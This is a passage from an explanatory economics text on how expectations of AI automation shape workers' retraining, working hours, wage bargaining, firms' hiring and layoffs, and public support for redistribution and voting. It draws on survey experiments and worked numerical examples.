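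*Human capital investment and perceived automation risks* (Innocenti and Golin, 2022) found that workers in 16 countries who feared automation were more likely to intend to train outside their workplace. The survey covered 18,000 workers, 30% of whom feared losing their job to technology, according to the Smith School of Enterprise and the Environment's *Employees who fear technology-induced unemployment more likely to retrain* (2022). People who believe they control what happens to them were also more inclined to retrain, and this link was stronger among those who feared automation.

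The link between fear of automation and training may not be causal, since ambitious people might both follow technology news more closely and take more courses. Golin and Rauh (2023), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, also found a strong link between fear and plans to retrain. They then ran an experiment in which they told workers how likely people in their occupation were to lose their jobs. This didn't change workers' plans to retrain or switch occupations, but it made them more interested in joining a union.

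Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner (2023), in *Automatability of Occupations, Workers’ Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train*, got a different result from a similar experiment. They told randomly chosen adults in Germany how much of their job machines could do. The information made respondents more worried about their professional future and more willing to take further training. Among those in highly automatable occupations, willingness rose by five percentage points, which closed much of the gap with workers in less automatable ones.

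The two experiments' results may differ because they asked about different things. Further training can mean a short course, perhaps during working hours, that helps a worker keep her present job. Retraining or switching occupations usually means giving up part of what she already knows, and when she has little time to earn back the cost, news of a higher risk may not make that worthwhile. The countries and the wording of the information could also explain some of the difference.

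Both experiments recorded what people said they would do. In practice, the employees most at risk of automation are the least likely to take part in work-related learning, according to earlier research cited in *Why are employees most susceptible to automation least likely to retrain?* (Jansen, Janssen and colleagues, 2025). The German experiment suggests that some of them don't know the risk, and information could help them. Others may know it but be unable to pay for a course or take time off. Employers could pay instead, but a firm that expects to automate a job has little reason to train the person who does it.

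## Hours, wage demands and hiring under the threat of automation

A worker who finds no training course worth taking can still respond to a forecast about AI by working longer hours while her job lasts or accepting lower pay to keep it. Her employer may believe the same forecast and so hire fewer people.

### Working more before the pay disappears

Suppose a worker's career has two equal halves. She cares equally about both, and her savings earn no interest. Her well-being in each half is

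ln C − ½N²

where C is what she consumes and N is how much she works, with a 40-hour week counting as 1. The second term makes each extra hour more unpleasant than the one before. If she expects the same hourly pay throughout, she works 40 hours a week and saves nothing.

If she expects paid work to disappear in the second half, she has to save enough now to live on then. Her best choice is to work 56.6 hours a week and save half of what she earns. The table gives her best choice under other expectations.

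| What she expects in the second half | Weekly hours now |
|---|---|
| The same hourly pay | 40.0 |
| Hourly pay 40% lower | 48.5 |
| No paid work | 56.6 |
| A 20% chance of no paid work | 48.1 |
| A 20% chance of no paid work, with benefits worth 40% of her old pay | 43.5 |
| No paid work, but a public income equal to her old pay | 40.0 |
| No paid work, but a public income twice her old pay | 29.3 |

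A worker with a 20% chance of losing all her pay works almost as much as she would if she were certain to lose 40% of it, because losing all of it would leave her with only her savings to live on. Benefits remove more than half of that effect.

In the last row, she expects to be rich and so works less now, which she can do only if she can borrow against the future income or has savings to spend. Otherwise she works 40 hours until the money arrives. Most people can save more easily than they can borrow, so a forecast of poverty should raise hours more reliably than a forecast of abundance lowers them.

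These figures assume that she changes her hours quite readily. If she were half as responsive, she would work about 50 hours instead of 56.6 when she expects no paid work later. In the version of Jaimovich and Rebelo's model with no wealth effect, hours depend only on today's pay, so neither forecast changes them. The lottery winners who kept working as before are therefore evidence against both responses.

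Some people work long hours mainly for a later reward. A junior lawyer may work 60 hours a week to become a partner in ten years. If she comes to expect that AI will leave few partners by then, she has less reason to stay late, though she also has more reason to save.

### The "permanent underclass" in San Francisco

Some young technology workers in San Francisco say they are working more because of what they expect from AI. They talk of a "permanent underclass", people who will be stuck at the bottom once AI can replace all human labor and nobody can earn their way up. *The Permanent Grind Class*, a newsletter essay by datastream, who knows many of these workers, reports that they usually bring up the idea as a joke, but then turn out to have been working harder than ever. People who were asked how much money they would need to escape gave figures from about $10 million to $50 million.

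Overtime alone won't earn anyone $10 million in a few years. Someone who saved $150,000 a year at a 3% return would need about 37 years to reach that sum. Shares in a successful startup or AI lab could be worth that much far sooner, so the long hours are partly a bet on one company. According to City Journal, the workers who worry most have good but not extraordinary pay, and envy people at the major labs who have already made enough to retire.

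The AI boom is also a reason to work long hours now, even for people who don't fear automation. In a radio discussion on KQED, one speaker attributed much of San Francisco's long-hours culture to a rush for venture capital and to young founders who want investors to see them as serious. The boom raises current pay, and fear of automation lowers expected future pay, so either one makes an hour of work worth more now than later. If the boom is the cause, hours should fall when investment falls sharply, even if people still expect AI to replace them.

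The extra hours seem to be real. Ramp's *Our data shows San Francisco tech workers are working Saturdays* (2025) examines restaurant and takeout payments on the company's corporate cards. From January to August 2025, San Francisco firms made a larger share of these payments between noon and midnight on Saturdays than they had a year earlier, an increase not seen in previous years. New York's increase was about a quarter as large and came mostly after 8 p.m., when people may have been out for dinner rather than working. The national change was small. In San Francisco the pattern extended beyond software firms, although Ramp's customers in other industries also tend to be keen on technology. The payment data don't show why people were working on Saturdays.

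Jasmine Sun interviewed more than 50 researchers, economists and policy experts before writing a New York Times essay on the underclass idea. Sun notes in a companion piece, *notes on AI, labor, and China* (jasmi.news), that most economists and AI experts don't expect the most extreme scenario. Sun found less fear of AI in China, where competition for jobs was fierce long before chatbots, and office workers mostly tried to master AI to outdo their colleagues. People can therefore work very long hours without believing that paid work is about to end.

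### Hours in the rest of the workforce

A wider survey found the opposite of what the two-period example predicts. WashU's *Research highlights who wins, loses in AI-influenced job market* reports on a December 2025 survey of nearly 2,000 Americans by three graduate students at Washington University in St. Louis. Workers who saw AI as a complement that makes them more useful had increased their effort since AI tools came out, while those who saw it as a substitute had not.

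The students' explanation, that AI does the easier tasks and leaves people more time for the hard ones, describes an effect of AI already in use. But if workers who fear replacement were trying to earn as much as possible first, their effort should have risen too. They may have had no way to earn more, since salaried employees don't immediately get paid more for working harder. It may also be common for people, like the lawyer, to put less effort into a career they expect to be short. The answers are people's own accounts of how their effort changed over three years, and workers who feel threatened may remember those years differently.

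Time diaries are a better record of hours. Since 2004 a US government survey has asked thousands of people each year to account for the previous day in 15-minute steps. *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) used about 124,000 of these diaries, excluding the technology industry, to compare occupations at the 25th and 75th percentiles of AI exposure. After ChatGPT's release, weekly hours in the more exposed occupations rose by 3.75 relative to the less exposed ones.

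Jiang and colleagues attribute the longer hours to higher productivity, closer monitoring by software and workers' weak bargaining position more than to fear of losing a job. They note that unemployment stayed stable, but this is weak evidence because people can fear layoffs that haven't happened. Their stronger evidence is that hours rose most where AI complements workers, who have less reason to fear being replaced. Hours also rose more in regions where people searched for AI more on Google, which could reflect either use of AI or worry about it. The diaries end in 2023, so they cover little more than a year after ChatGPT's release.

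Salman found that drivers worked slightly longer hours in places with more ties to robotaxi cities, which is the closest case of anticipation. They may have wanted to earn more before self-driving trucks arrived, or they may have had more loads to carry because fewer newcomers were getting licenses.

### Why a firm that could automate can pay less

Workers can also respond to the threat of automation by asking for lower wages. Economists Sylvain Leduc and Zheng Liu argue that a machine can hold down wages even if the firm never buys it. In their model, it takes time and money for firms and workers to find each other, so each pair has a range of wages that both would accept. A firm that can't fill a vacancy may automate the job instead, and having this alternative gives it more bargaining power over wages.

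Suppose a worker would produce 100 for a firm and could get 50 elsewhere. Without her, the firm would produce nothing. Any wage between 50 and 100 is better for both than no deal. If they split the gain of 50 equally, she earns 75 and the firm keeps 25.

Now suppose the firm could buy a machine that does the same work for 90. Without her, it would still make 10, so the gain from hiring her is only 100 − 50 − 10 = 40. She gets half of that on top of her 50, which makes 70. The firm doesn't buy the machine, because she is cheaper, but the machine has cost her 5. For any machine that costs between 50 and 100,

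wage = (50 + cost of the machine) / 2

At a cost of 60 she earns 55. Below 50 the firm buys the machine.

The worker's beliefs also affect her wage. If she thinks the machine costs 60 when it costs 90, she may settle for 55 although the firm would have agreed to 70, and so lose another 15. In the survey behind *What is Work For?* (2026), workers who saw a higher risk that AI would take their job reported a lower reservation wage, the least they would accept. The difference was 1.4 to 4.5 percentage points for each standard deviation of perceived risk, depending on age and on what people valued about work. This is a correlation, and people in weak positions may both worry more and ask for less.

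A machine that is only forecast weakens the worker's bargaining position much less than one the firm could already buy. Suppose she is negotiating a two-year contract, no machine is available this year, and there is a 50% chance that one costing 90 will be available next year. If the firm turned her away and left the job empty, it could expect to make only 5 over the two years, so the deal would give her 73.75 a year instead of 75. The loss of bargaining power therefore comes mostly from technology that already exists but that firms haven't adopted, rather than from anticipation alone or from AI in use.

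### How large the bargaining effect has been

Leduc and Liu (2019), in *Are Workers Losing to Robots?*, fitted their model to US data on unemployment, vacancies, wages and productivity from 1985 to 2018. The labor share fell from about 63% in 2000 to 56% in 2018. In the model, it would have fallen only to about 59.5% if automation had stayed at its long-run average, so automation accounts for about half of the fall. That half includes the effect of jobs that firms actually automated, so the effect of the threat alone must be smaller. The estimate also depends on the model, because Leduc and Liu used it to infer the amount of automation from the other data.

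In the model, automation also creates jobs. A firm that posts a vacancy may find nobody to fill it, but it loses less if it can automate the job instead, so firms post more vacancies. Unemployment therefore falls even as workers' share of income falls.

Leduc and Liu (2024), in *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations*, add that the threat of automation makes unemployment swing more. In a boom, a machine's output is more valuable, so the threat grows just when competition for workers would normally push wages up. Wages therefore rise little, each new hire is more profitable, and firms create more jobs. In a recession the threat fades, so wages don't fall much and firms cut hiring more.

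Arnoud's *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining* (2019) tests whether the threat of automation lowers wages by combining the Current Population Survey, a large US household survey, with an index of how easily machines could do each occupation's work. Workers in occupations that were easier to automate earned less, and extra years of experience raised their pay by less. But the survey doesn't record whether a worker's own employer had automated, so some of the difference may come from automation that had already happened. Equitable Growth's *Automation threat and wage bargaining* (2018) describes an earlier plan to use British data that link workers to their employers, which would help separate the effect of the threat from that of actual automation.

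Arnoud found a larger loss of pay where unions were stronger, and the bargaining example shows how this can happen. If a union wins the worker 80% of the gain instead of half, she earns 90 without the machine and 82 with it. She loses 8 instead of 5 because she had a larger share of the gain, but she is still paid more than a worker without a union.

German evidence differs. *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power* (Byambasuren, 2025) estimates that German manufacturing workers receive, on average, 79 cents of each euro of value that an extra unit of their work produces. Greater local exposure to robots gave employers more power over workers in routine jobs, but in parts of East Germany with weaker unions. German unions and works councils may be able to stop a firm from replacing people, in which case threatening to automate gains the firm nothing. To rule out local causes, Byambasuren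 predicted each region's exposure from the spread of robots in other rich European countries. But exposure still includes robots that local firms had already installed, so this study doesn't isolate the threat either.

### When a threat raises pay and when it lowers it

The model of an occupation expected to disappear predicts that the threat of automation raises pay, because young people won't enter the occupation without an obsolescence rent, meaning extra pay to make up for its expected disappearance. Leduc and Liu predict that the threat lowers pay. Both can be right, because young people who haven't chosen an occupation can stay away, while a trained driver with a mortgage has to bargain with whoever is hiring.

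While the machine is only a forecast, the bargaining effect is weak, as in the two-year contract, but young people already have a reason to choose other work. The bargaining effect becomes strong once firms can buy the machine, even if it costs too much to be worth buying.

Both forces act when a machine already exists, is too expensive to adopt now and is likely to get cheaper, which may describe AI in many office jobs. In the earlier example, a 20% chance of a later collapse in pay raised the wage that young workers required by 6.7%. A machine costing 90 lowers the bargained wage from 75 to 70, also 6.7%. Pay could therefore stay about the same even though the threat was pushing it in both directions.

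Hiring can help to show whether young people are avoiding threatened occupations or firms have gained bargaining power. In the first case, firms advertise jobs they can't fill, and in the second, they create more jobs at lower pay and fill them. The evidence on pay is mixed. Arnoud found lower wages in threatened US occupations, while Cavounidis and colleagues found slightly faster earnings growth in occupations that computers were more likely to take over. Neither study measured workers' expectations.

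### Why forecasts should cut hiring before they cause layoffs

Suppose it costs a firm $40,000 to recruit and train a junior employee, who then brings in $12,000 a year more than her pay. Over ten years the firm gains a net $80,000. If it expects AI to do her work after two years, it expects to lose $16,000, so it doesn't hire her. But if she already works there, the firm has spent the $40,000, and she still brings in $12,000 a year more than her pay until AI can replace her. A firm that believes the forecast should therefore stop hiring and keep the people it has. Raymond and Dillon found this pattern at firms that adopted Copilot.

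*Beliefs about Bots* tested employers' beliefs in an experiment with 1,736 German tax advisory firms between November 2024 and April 2025. For each of four occupations, respondents first estimated the percentage of core tasks that machines could already do. The researchers then showed randomly chosen firms the estimates of a government research institute, which were 100% for tax clerks, 80% for certified tax assistants, 62% for tax advisors and 57% for auditors. Almost all firms had underestimated the figure for clerks. Firms that saw all four figures raised their own estimates by 9 to 13 percentage points.

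The firms' plans to hire and dismiss people over the next three years did not change significantly. They also posted as many vacancies as before, according to Germany's largest collection of job advertisements. However, the news raised their expected revenue growth by 1.6 percentage points, expected profit growth by 2.6 and expected wage growth by only 0.3. The firms also became about five points more likely to plan further training for their staff.

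Leduc and Liu's mechanism would suggest lower pay once employers learn they could automate. But there were more than 3.5 vacancies for every unemployed tax clerk, so a clerk who disliked an offer could easily find another. Firms also had reasons to keep clerks. Some wrote that clients want to talk to a person, and some clients still bring in a year's receipts in a shoebox. The state fixes many fees, so a firm that saves time earns more by serving more clients.

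The experiment doesn't rule out anticipatory hiring cuts elsewhere. The typical firm had nine employees and was unlikely to find any it could spare. The information also covered what current technology could do, not what AI would do by 2030. Among firms that already used AI regularly, the information reduced both planned hiring and planned dismissals, as expected from the training example.

### How far to trust layoffs blamed on AI

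American finance executives expect AI to cause few job losses soon. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 734 of them in late 2025. Large firms said AI had barely changed their employment in 2025 but expected it to cut employment by 0.7% in 2026. Small firms expected a slight increase. Weighted to match the US economy, the answers implied about 500,000 fewer jobs in 2026, or less than 0.4% of the workforce. Half of the firms wrote that AI would replace no roles.

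Chief executives' forecasts sound far more dramatic. Tom's Hardware's *Executives are cutting jobs for an AI future that hasn't fully arrived* reports a survey by the consultancy Mercer in which 99% of CEOs expected AI and automation to reduce headcount at least somewhat within two years. The two surveys are compatible, because the 99% would include a CEO who expects to cut ten jobs out of 10,000. Only 32% of executives in the Mercer survey thought their organization was good at combining people with AI.

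Many firms have cut jobs without clear gains from AI. Angelo (2026) reports a survey by the research firm Gartner of 350 executives at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue. About 80% said their companies had cut staff, but the cuts did not correlate with higher returns on AI. If AI had made those jobs unnecessary, the firms that cut them should have seen better returns. *90 Percent of Execs Say Oops, AI Didn't Help Productivity* (Tangermann, 2026) reports another survey, in which more than 90% of executives saw no effect of AI on employment and almost as many saw none on productivity.

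A layoff based only on a forecast is hard to justify in the training example, because the firm gives up $12,000 a year before it has a replacement. Such a layoff may also make the forecast less likely to come true. The researcher Mark Ma reports in Fortune (2026) that layoffs damage employees' attitudes toward AI, which are among the strongest predictors of whether a firm using AI becomes more productive. Ma and colleagues drew on millions of job reviews and hundreds of AI investments and layoff announcements.

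Firms that lay people off early may therefore have other motives, such as paying for AI or making cuts they would have made anyway. People Managing People cites a December 2025 poll by Resume.org in which 59% of hiring managers said they emphasized AI when explaining layoffs because stakeholders received that explanation better than financial trouble. The poll is weak evidence for the exact figure because Resume.org sells job-search services, but managers have little reason to make up an embarrassing answer.

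Planning for AI is also incomplete at most firms. *Only 11% of firms have fully planned for AI impact* (Mitchell, 2026) reports on a survey of 775 leaders by the Conference Board, a business research group. Besides the 11% with full plans, another 35% had included AI in workforce plans for only part of the business, and about a third were still discussing it. Most cuts blamed on AI are unlikely to follow from a careful forecast of which jobs it will do.

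Some job cuts follow real productivity gains. Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026) describes Goldman Sachs research that found output per worker rising quickly in a few AI-heavy US industries while their payrolls shrank. The research suggests that wider job losses tend not to happen until a recession, whereas in Leduc and Liu's model firms automate more in booms. A firm might buy AI software in good years but dismiss workers only when sales fall, in which case both AI and the recession would have caused the job losses.

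Layoff announcements are therefore a poor measure of how many jobs AI, or the expectation of it, has removed. They can overstate the number when firms use AI as an excuse, and understate it where naming AI as the reason is risky. Sun cites a Beijing arbitration case which found that dismissing someone because AI can do their job breaks Chinese labor law, so firms there have a reason to give another explanation. Total announced layoffs don't help much either, because a fall in other layoffs could hide a rise in those caused by AI. The US total from January to October 2026 was 617,189, down 44% from a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *More Than Half of U.S. Managers Expect Early 2027 Layoffs* (2026).

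The bigger omission is hiring, since a firm that expects AI to do junior work can leave the job unadvertised and have nothing to announce. In Baslandze and colleagues' survey, executives expected AI to take over mainly routine clerical tasks. Such answers are probably more reliable than executives' explanations for a particular layoff, because executives gain less by distorting them. To find hiring cuts based on forecasts, researchers would need to ask firms what they expect from AI, then compare vacancies at firms that use the same tools today but have different expectations of next year's tools.

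## How fear of automation changes views on redistribution and voting

A worker who can't retrain or earn more before AI reaches her job can still vote for a government that will support her afterward. Economists give two reasons why she might. If she expects to end up poorer than average, taxes and transfers will leave her better off. If she isn't sure how she will fare, they insure her against a fall in income.

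### Why a well-paid worker might want a higher tax

Suppose the government taxes all income at the same rate, t, and divides the revenue equally. Each person then gains

t × (average income − own income)

so people with below-average incomes want the tax and people with above-average incomes don't. Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard built a theory of the size of government on this conflict in 1981.

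The translator from the earlier example earns $50,000. Suppose average income is $45,000 and the tax rate is 20%.

| Situation | Her income | Average income | Tax she pays | Payment she gets | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $50,000 | $45,000 | $10,000 | $9,000 | −$1,000 |
| AI cuts her pay | $30,000 | $45,000 | $6,000 | $9,000 | $3,000 |
| AI cuts her pay and makes owners richer | $30,000 | $60,000 | $6,000 | $12,000 | $6,000 |

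She expects to earn $50,000 a year for ten years and then $30,000 a year for 25 years. The tax would cost her $10,000 over the first period and bring her $75,000 over the second, so she should vote for it now, even though she still earns more than average. If she thought only about this year, she would vote against it. If AI also raised average income to $60,000, she would gain even more.

Now suppose she thinks there is only a 30% chance that AI will cut her pay. On average, the tax would then cost her $5,000 over her career. She may still want it, because it takes $1,000 a year from her when she earns $50,000 and gives her $3,000 a year when she earns $30,000 and needs the money more. If a dollar's value to her is inversely proportional to what she spends, and she spends all her income each year, she should favor the tax whenever she puts the risk above about 24%. If she cared only about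 the average gain or loss in dollars, the threshold would be 35%. Respondents to Hartley and colleagues' survey put the risk at 20% on average for the next two years alone.

She could also save the $10,000 by waiting to vote for the tax until her pay falls, but by then she might be outnumbered. Suppose 100 workers like her each face a 30% chance of a pay cut. Today all 100 want the tax. In ten years, about 30 will have lost pay and still want it, and the other 70 will vote against it. Insurance is therefore easiest to pass before people know who will need it. Waiting is safer if AI is going to cut almost everyone's pay, because a majority will still want the tax later.

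### Why a forecast might not change her vote

Distrust of government can cancel the gain. If the translator thinks the government would waste a third of the revenue, she expects a payment of $6,000 instead of $9,000. She would also pay $6,000 in tax after her pay falls, so she would expect no gain even then.

A worker may also blame the wrong cause. If she thinks immigrants or imports are taking jobs like hers, she has a reason to vote for border controls or tariffs, even if the real threat is a machine. Or she may know the threat is a machine and think it fair for a firm to use one.

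The simplest reason that expecting automation may not increase support for redistribution is that many workers expect AI to take jobs in their industry but not their own. A worker's gain from a redistributive tax depends on her own future income, so these workers have no selfish reason to want one, though they may want it for the sake of others.

### When workers learn that others fear more

Golin and Rauh tested the theory most directly, because they gave workers news about their own occupation. In March and April 2022, they asked 4,284 US workers aged 24 to 54 how likely they were to lose their job, or not find one, within ten years because of automation, robots or AI. The average answer was 35%, and 38% of workers put the risk above 50%.

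They then showed a random half of the workers the average answer that people in the same occupation had given in 2020. They told half of this group that the number came from expert economists at Oxford and the other half that it came from people in similar jobs, but the stated source made no clear difference. About 55% of the workers who saw the number had given a lower estimate themselves.

The table shows what changed among workers who saw a number at least 50 points higher than their own, compared with similar workers who saw no number.

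| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Preferred average income tax rate | Up 4 percentage points |
| Preferred universal basic income | Up 77 log points |
| Sees inequality as a problem | Up 10 percentage points |
| Stated chance of joining a union | Up 9.3 percentage points |
| Stated chance of retraining or changing occupation | No clear change |
| Party they plan to vote for | No clear change |

A rise of 77 log points would mean that the preferred basic income more than doubled. But the measure is sensitive to workers who initially wanted none. It would rise by about the same amount if one worker in eight moved from nothing to $500 a month and nobody else changed their mind.

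Overall, this very bad news raised demand for redistribution by 0.34 standard deviations, enough to move a typical worker from the middle of the sample to about the 63rd percentile. Milder bad news raised it by 0.12 standard deviations. Good news didn't systematically lower it, though the theory implies that people who learn they are safer should want less insurance. But very good news reduced support for spending on adult training and on income support for the poor.

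Workers who received bad news also tended to favor more public money for adult training, although this result was not always statistically significant. Their own training plans did not change, perhaps because retraining means giving up time and pay, while voting for public training requires almost no sacrifice.

The experiment also shows that simple correlations can be misleading. Among workers who saw no number, those with no fear of automation wanted an average income tax rate below 15%, while those certain of losing their job wanted a rate of about a third, a gap of at least 18 points. Very bad news raised the preferred rate by only 4 points. Part of the gap is probably because people who already favor high taxes are also more worried about automation. But workers may also have believed only part of what they saw, in which case the experiment understates the effect of a real change in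 belief.

### Reassurance and distant dates

If fear of automation makes people want more redistribution, reassurance should make them want less. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) tested this in *The End of Work Feels Near*, using an early 2019 survey of 5,147 people aged 18 to 55 in the US and Germany, all working or looking for work. More than half expected digital technology to raise unemployment, and about 10% expected it to lower unemployment. Just over a quarter worried about becoming unemployed themselves within five years.

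One group read that research covering 17 countries had found robots did not reduce total hours worked. Their worry about unemployment in general fell by 0.15 standard deviations, but worry about their own jobs did not change significantly. A second group read that robots had shifted work from less skilled to more skilled people. This had little effect, probably because almost 90% of respondents already expected automation to affect social groups unequally.

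On average, the reassurance did not change which policies people wanted, but people responded in opposite ways. Before the experiment, respondents had said whether they thought technology would raise or lower the value of human work.

- Optimists wanted less government support after the reassurance, as the insurance motive predicts.
- People with neutral views wanted slightly more.
- Pessimists became less worried about unemployment but did not change their views on policy.

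Arntz and colleagues suggest that some neutral respondents had thought the problem too big for the government to solve, and that the good news made policy seem worth trying. The effect on neutral respondents was fairly weak and this explanation is speculative, but it suggests that fear can reduce support for redistribution if people conclude that nothing will help.

The theory also implies that the timing of job losses matters. AI that takes jobs in 2030 should worry a 45-year-old more than AI that takes them in 2060, when she will probably have retired. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this with 2,440 US adults in March 2024 (*Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, UC Merced, 2025). Three groups read that experts expected transformative AI to cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a fourth group read no forecast. Taken together, the forecasts raised concern about losing jobs to technology.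 But they did not change support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or public funding for retraining, and closer dates generally had no more effect than distant ones.

UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss. Self-interest can't easily explain that, since most adults in 2024 will have stopped working by 2060. Menon and Zhang suggest people found the distant date more believable. A warning of mass job loss by 2026 may have seemed so unlikely in early 2024 that people ignored it. Respondents might react differently in late 2026, after seeing AI do much of the work of programmers.

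### Blame and fairness

Ladreit (2022), in *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, asked whether people want more government help when machines cause layoffs than when they don't know the cause. In a survey, 2,977 US adults read a short news story about a food manufacturer laying off 20% of its staff. Some versions added that machines would do part of the work.

Telling people that machines caused the job losses did not significantly change their support for retraining, financial aid, taxes and regulation for firms, tariffs or limits on immigration. Among those who weren't told the cause, close to 75% already supported retraining and financial aid for the workers, so support for these two policies had limited room to rise.

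The story about machines made people more pessimistic about how technology affects American jobs, but not about their own jobs. They did not think the layoffs were more unfair, and the share who said firms are justified in replacing people with machines that do better work more cheaply rose by 4.2 percentage points, from 35.7%. Respondents seem to have accepted automation as an ordinary business decision.

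According to Golin and Rauh's summary, Jeffrey (2021) found in *Automation and the Future of Work* that people wanted more redistribution when political rhetoric about automation heightened their concern about fairness. In later work by Jeffrey and Matakos, information about automation and inequality had little effect on most people but changed the views of those who had recently lost work during the pandemic. Ladreit found no such effect among people who had ever been unemployed. The results may differ because older layoffs probably influence people's views less than recent ones, and because the studies used different comparison groups.

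Trust in government did not change how people responded to Ladreit's story. Before reading it, some respondents learned that the World Bank ranks the US government among the most effective in the world. They supported each policy about as much as everyone else did. This experiment therefore offers little support for the distrust explanation, though it is plausible in the translator's case.

There is better evidence that people blame the wrong cause for job losses. Respondents who said they had once lost a job to a robot or to foreign competition were more likely than others to favor tariffs and limits on immigration when the story gave no cause for the layoffs, but not when it named machines as the cause. Some people apparently blame foreigners when they don't know why jobs are disappearing.

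A forecast about AI identifies the technology as the cause, which should make this mistake less likely. But some people may support immigration limits even when they know that AI is responsible. In *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026) surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians in November 2023 and grouped them by how they expected a firm's use of AI to affect profits, prices, wages and hiring.

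| Group | Share | Typical view |
|---|---|---|
| Substituters | 37.5% | AI replaces workers and benefits only firms |
| Complementers | 33.5% | AI makes workers better at their jobs and improves products |
| Uncertain | 17% | Don't know |
| Skeptics | 12% | AI makes little difference |

Respondents could choose up to three policies from a list of ten. Regulating AI and retraining workers were the most popular in every group. Substituters were more likely than complementers to choose taxing AI, regulating it and reducing immigration, especially of low-skilled workers. Complementers were more likely to choose education and retraining. Borwein and colleagues suggest that substituters may see immigrants as additional competitors for a shrinking number of jobs. If so, they aren't blaming immigrants for the job losses. A translator who expects AI to halve the number of translation jobs by 2035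 has a reason to want fewer rivals for those that remain.

### Why the experiments seem to disagree

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, ran the largest of these experiments, with 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy in the fall of 2024. Randomly chosen respondents read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation and AI from a fictional politician. Among respondents who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

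| Study | What respondents learned | Effect on worry | Effect on policy views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golin and Rauh | How much others in their occupation fear automation | Used to create good or bad news | More redistribution after bad news |
| Arntz and colleagues | Robots have not cut total hours worked | Down for jobs in general | Opposite changes that cancel out |
| Menon and Zhang | AI will take jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060 | Up slightly | None |
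| Ladreit | Machines caused a firm's layoffs | Up for American jobs, not own job | None |
| Battiston and colleagues | A politician's view of AI | None for own job | More or less intervention, depending on the statement |

Golin and Rauh found clear effects on views about redistribution, and only they gave people a number for workers like themselves. This fits the theory, in which a person's gain from the tax depends only on her own expected income. The other studies mostly changed beliefs about the economy, which should matter less to someone who feels her own job is safe.

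Some of the studies may also have been too small to find an effect. Arntz and colleagues cite an estimate that a survey experiment needs at least 700 people per group to reliably detect an effect of 0.15 standard deviations. Menon and Zhang had about 610 per group, and Ladreit designed the survey to detect an effect of 0.13. Either could have missed an effect of 0.12, the effect of mildly bad news in Golin and Rauh's experiment. The safest reading is that general news about automation has at most a small effect on the policies people want, and personal news can have a moderate one.

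The experiments also suggest that people who fear AI don't necessarily want the government to give them money. Anelli and colleagues (2025) showed workers videos of a language model doing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. According to Battiston and colleagues, the videos raised support for regulating AI and taxing automation, but not for ordinary redistribution. In the tax example, the translator loses $20,000 a year and gets back only $3,000, so she would much rather keep her old pay. A rule that delays AI may therefore appeal to her more than a transfer, even if it costs the rest of the country more than she gains. In Karger and colleagues' survey, the public preferred a job guarantee to a basic income, which fits the same pattern.

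The main weakness of all these results is that the effects may not last. Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of their respondents again about two months later and found no remaining effect on policy views. Arntz and colleagues followed up after four weeks and could not tell whether the reassurance had lasted. A forecast read once in a survey may be too brief to matter. Outside surveys, voters hear about AI every week from many sources, which may contradict one another.

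### From opinions to votes

At the end of their first survey, Battiston and colleagues asked respondents whether they would sign a petition on AI and automation. About 43% said they would and were then given a link to the petition on Change.org, but only about 3% of all respondents signed. Of those who signed, 52% chose a balanced petition, 36% a pessimistic one and 12% an optimistic one.

The statements did not help politicians mobilize people either. The pessimistic statement had no significant effect on willingness to sign a petition, while the optimistic and balanced statements each reduced it by 3 to 3.5 percentage points. Battiston and colleagues think these results help explain why parties had said so little about AI by 2024.

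In the German and American experiment, the change in opinions largely did not carry over to actions either. Arntz and colleagues entered each respondent in a lottery for 1,000 dollars or euros and asked in advance how much they would give to charities, including a food bank and a program for children from poor families, if they won. The reassurance about robots had largely no effect on these decisions, which involved real money, or on respondents' stated career plans.

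Unlike a signature or a donation, a vote is a choice between parties that also differ on taxes, abortion and immigration, and most people who vote would do so even if AI didn't exist. Someone may want a basic income because of AI and still vote for a party that opposes it. In Golin and Rauh's experiment, news about automation risk changed people's views on taxes, but there was no clear pattern in which party they planned to support. Very bad news did lead workers to place themselves about 0.2 standard deviations further to the political left.

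Worse-than-expected news also made workers more likely to say they wouldn't vote. The estimated increase was 5.1 percentage points for news 100 points worse than expected, so for most people the effect would be about a point or less. The estimate is also uncertain, because when Golin and Rauh split the news into good and bad, neither effect was significant on its own. If the pattern is real, it works against redistribution, since the people who come to want it out of fear are also less likely to vote.

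Studies of actual elections find larger changes, and in the opposite political direction. Research on the 2016 US presidential election and on western Europe links automation to more support for right-wing populists. One of the European studies, by Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, also found a much smaller rise in support for the radical left. These studies mostly compare places or workers with different exposure to machines that firms had already installed, so they measure the political effect of automation along with any fear it caused, and can't show what a forecast alone would do. Guiso and colleagues argue that financial crises matter more for populism than automation does, because automation creates winners as well as losers.

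Experiments and elections may show different effects because voters don't always blame automation for lost jobs. Golin and Rauh told workers that the threat was automation, and workers moved left. In a town where a factory has closed, politicians may tell voters that trade and immigration are to blame, and Ladreit's results suggest that some will believe it. But fear of robots also correlates with votes for the radical right, which is harder to explain by mistaken blame, since these voters know about the robots. They may vote that way for other reasons, such as low pay or where they live.

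Borwein and colleagues compared people's beliefs about AI with how they had voted. American substituters were more likely than complementers to have voted for Donald Trump in 2020, while Canadian substituters were more likely to have voted for the New Democratic Party, a left-wing party with close ties to unions. The belief therefore doesn't determine a person's vote by itself.

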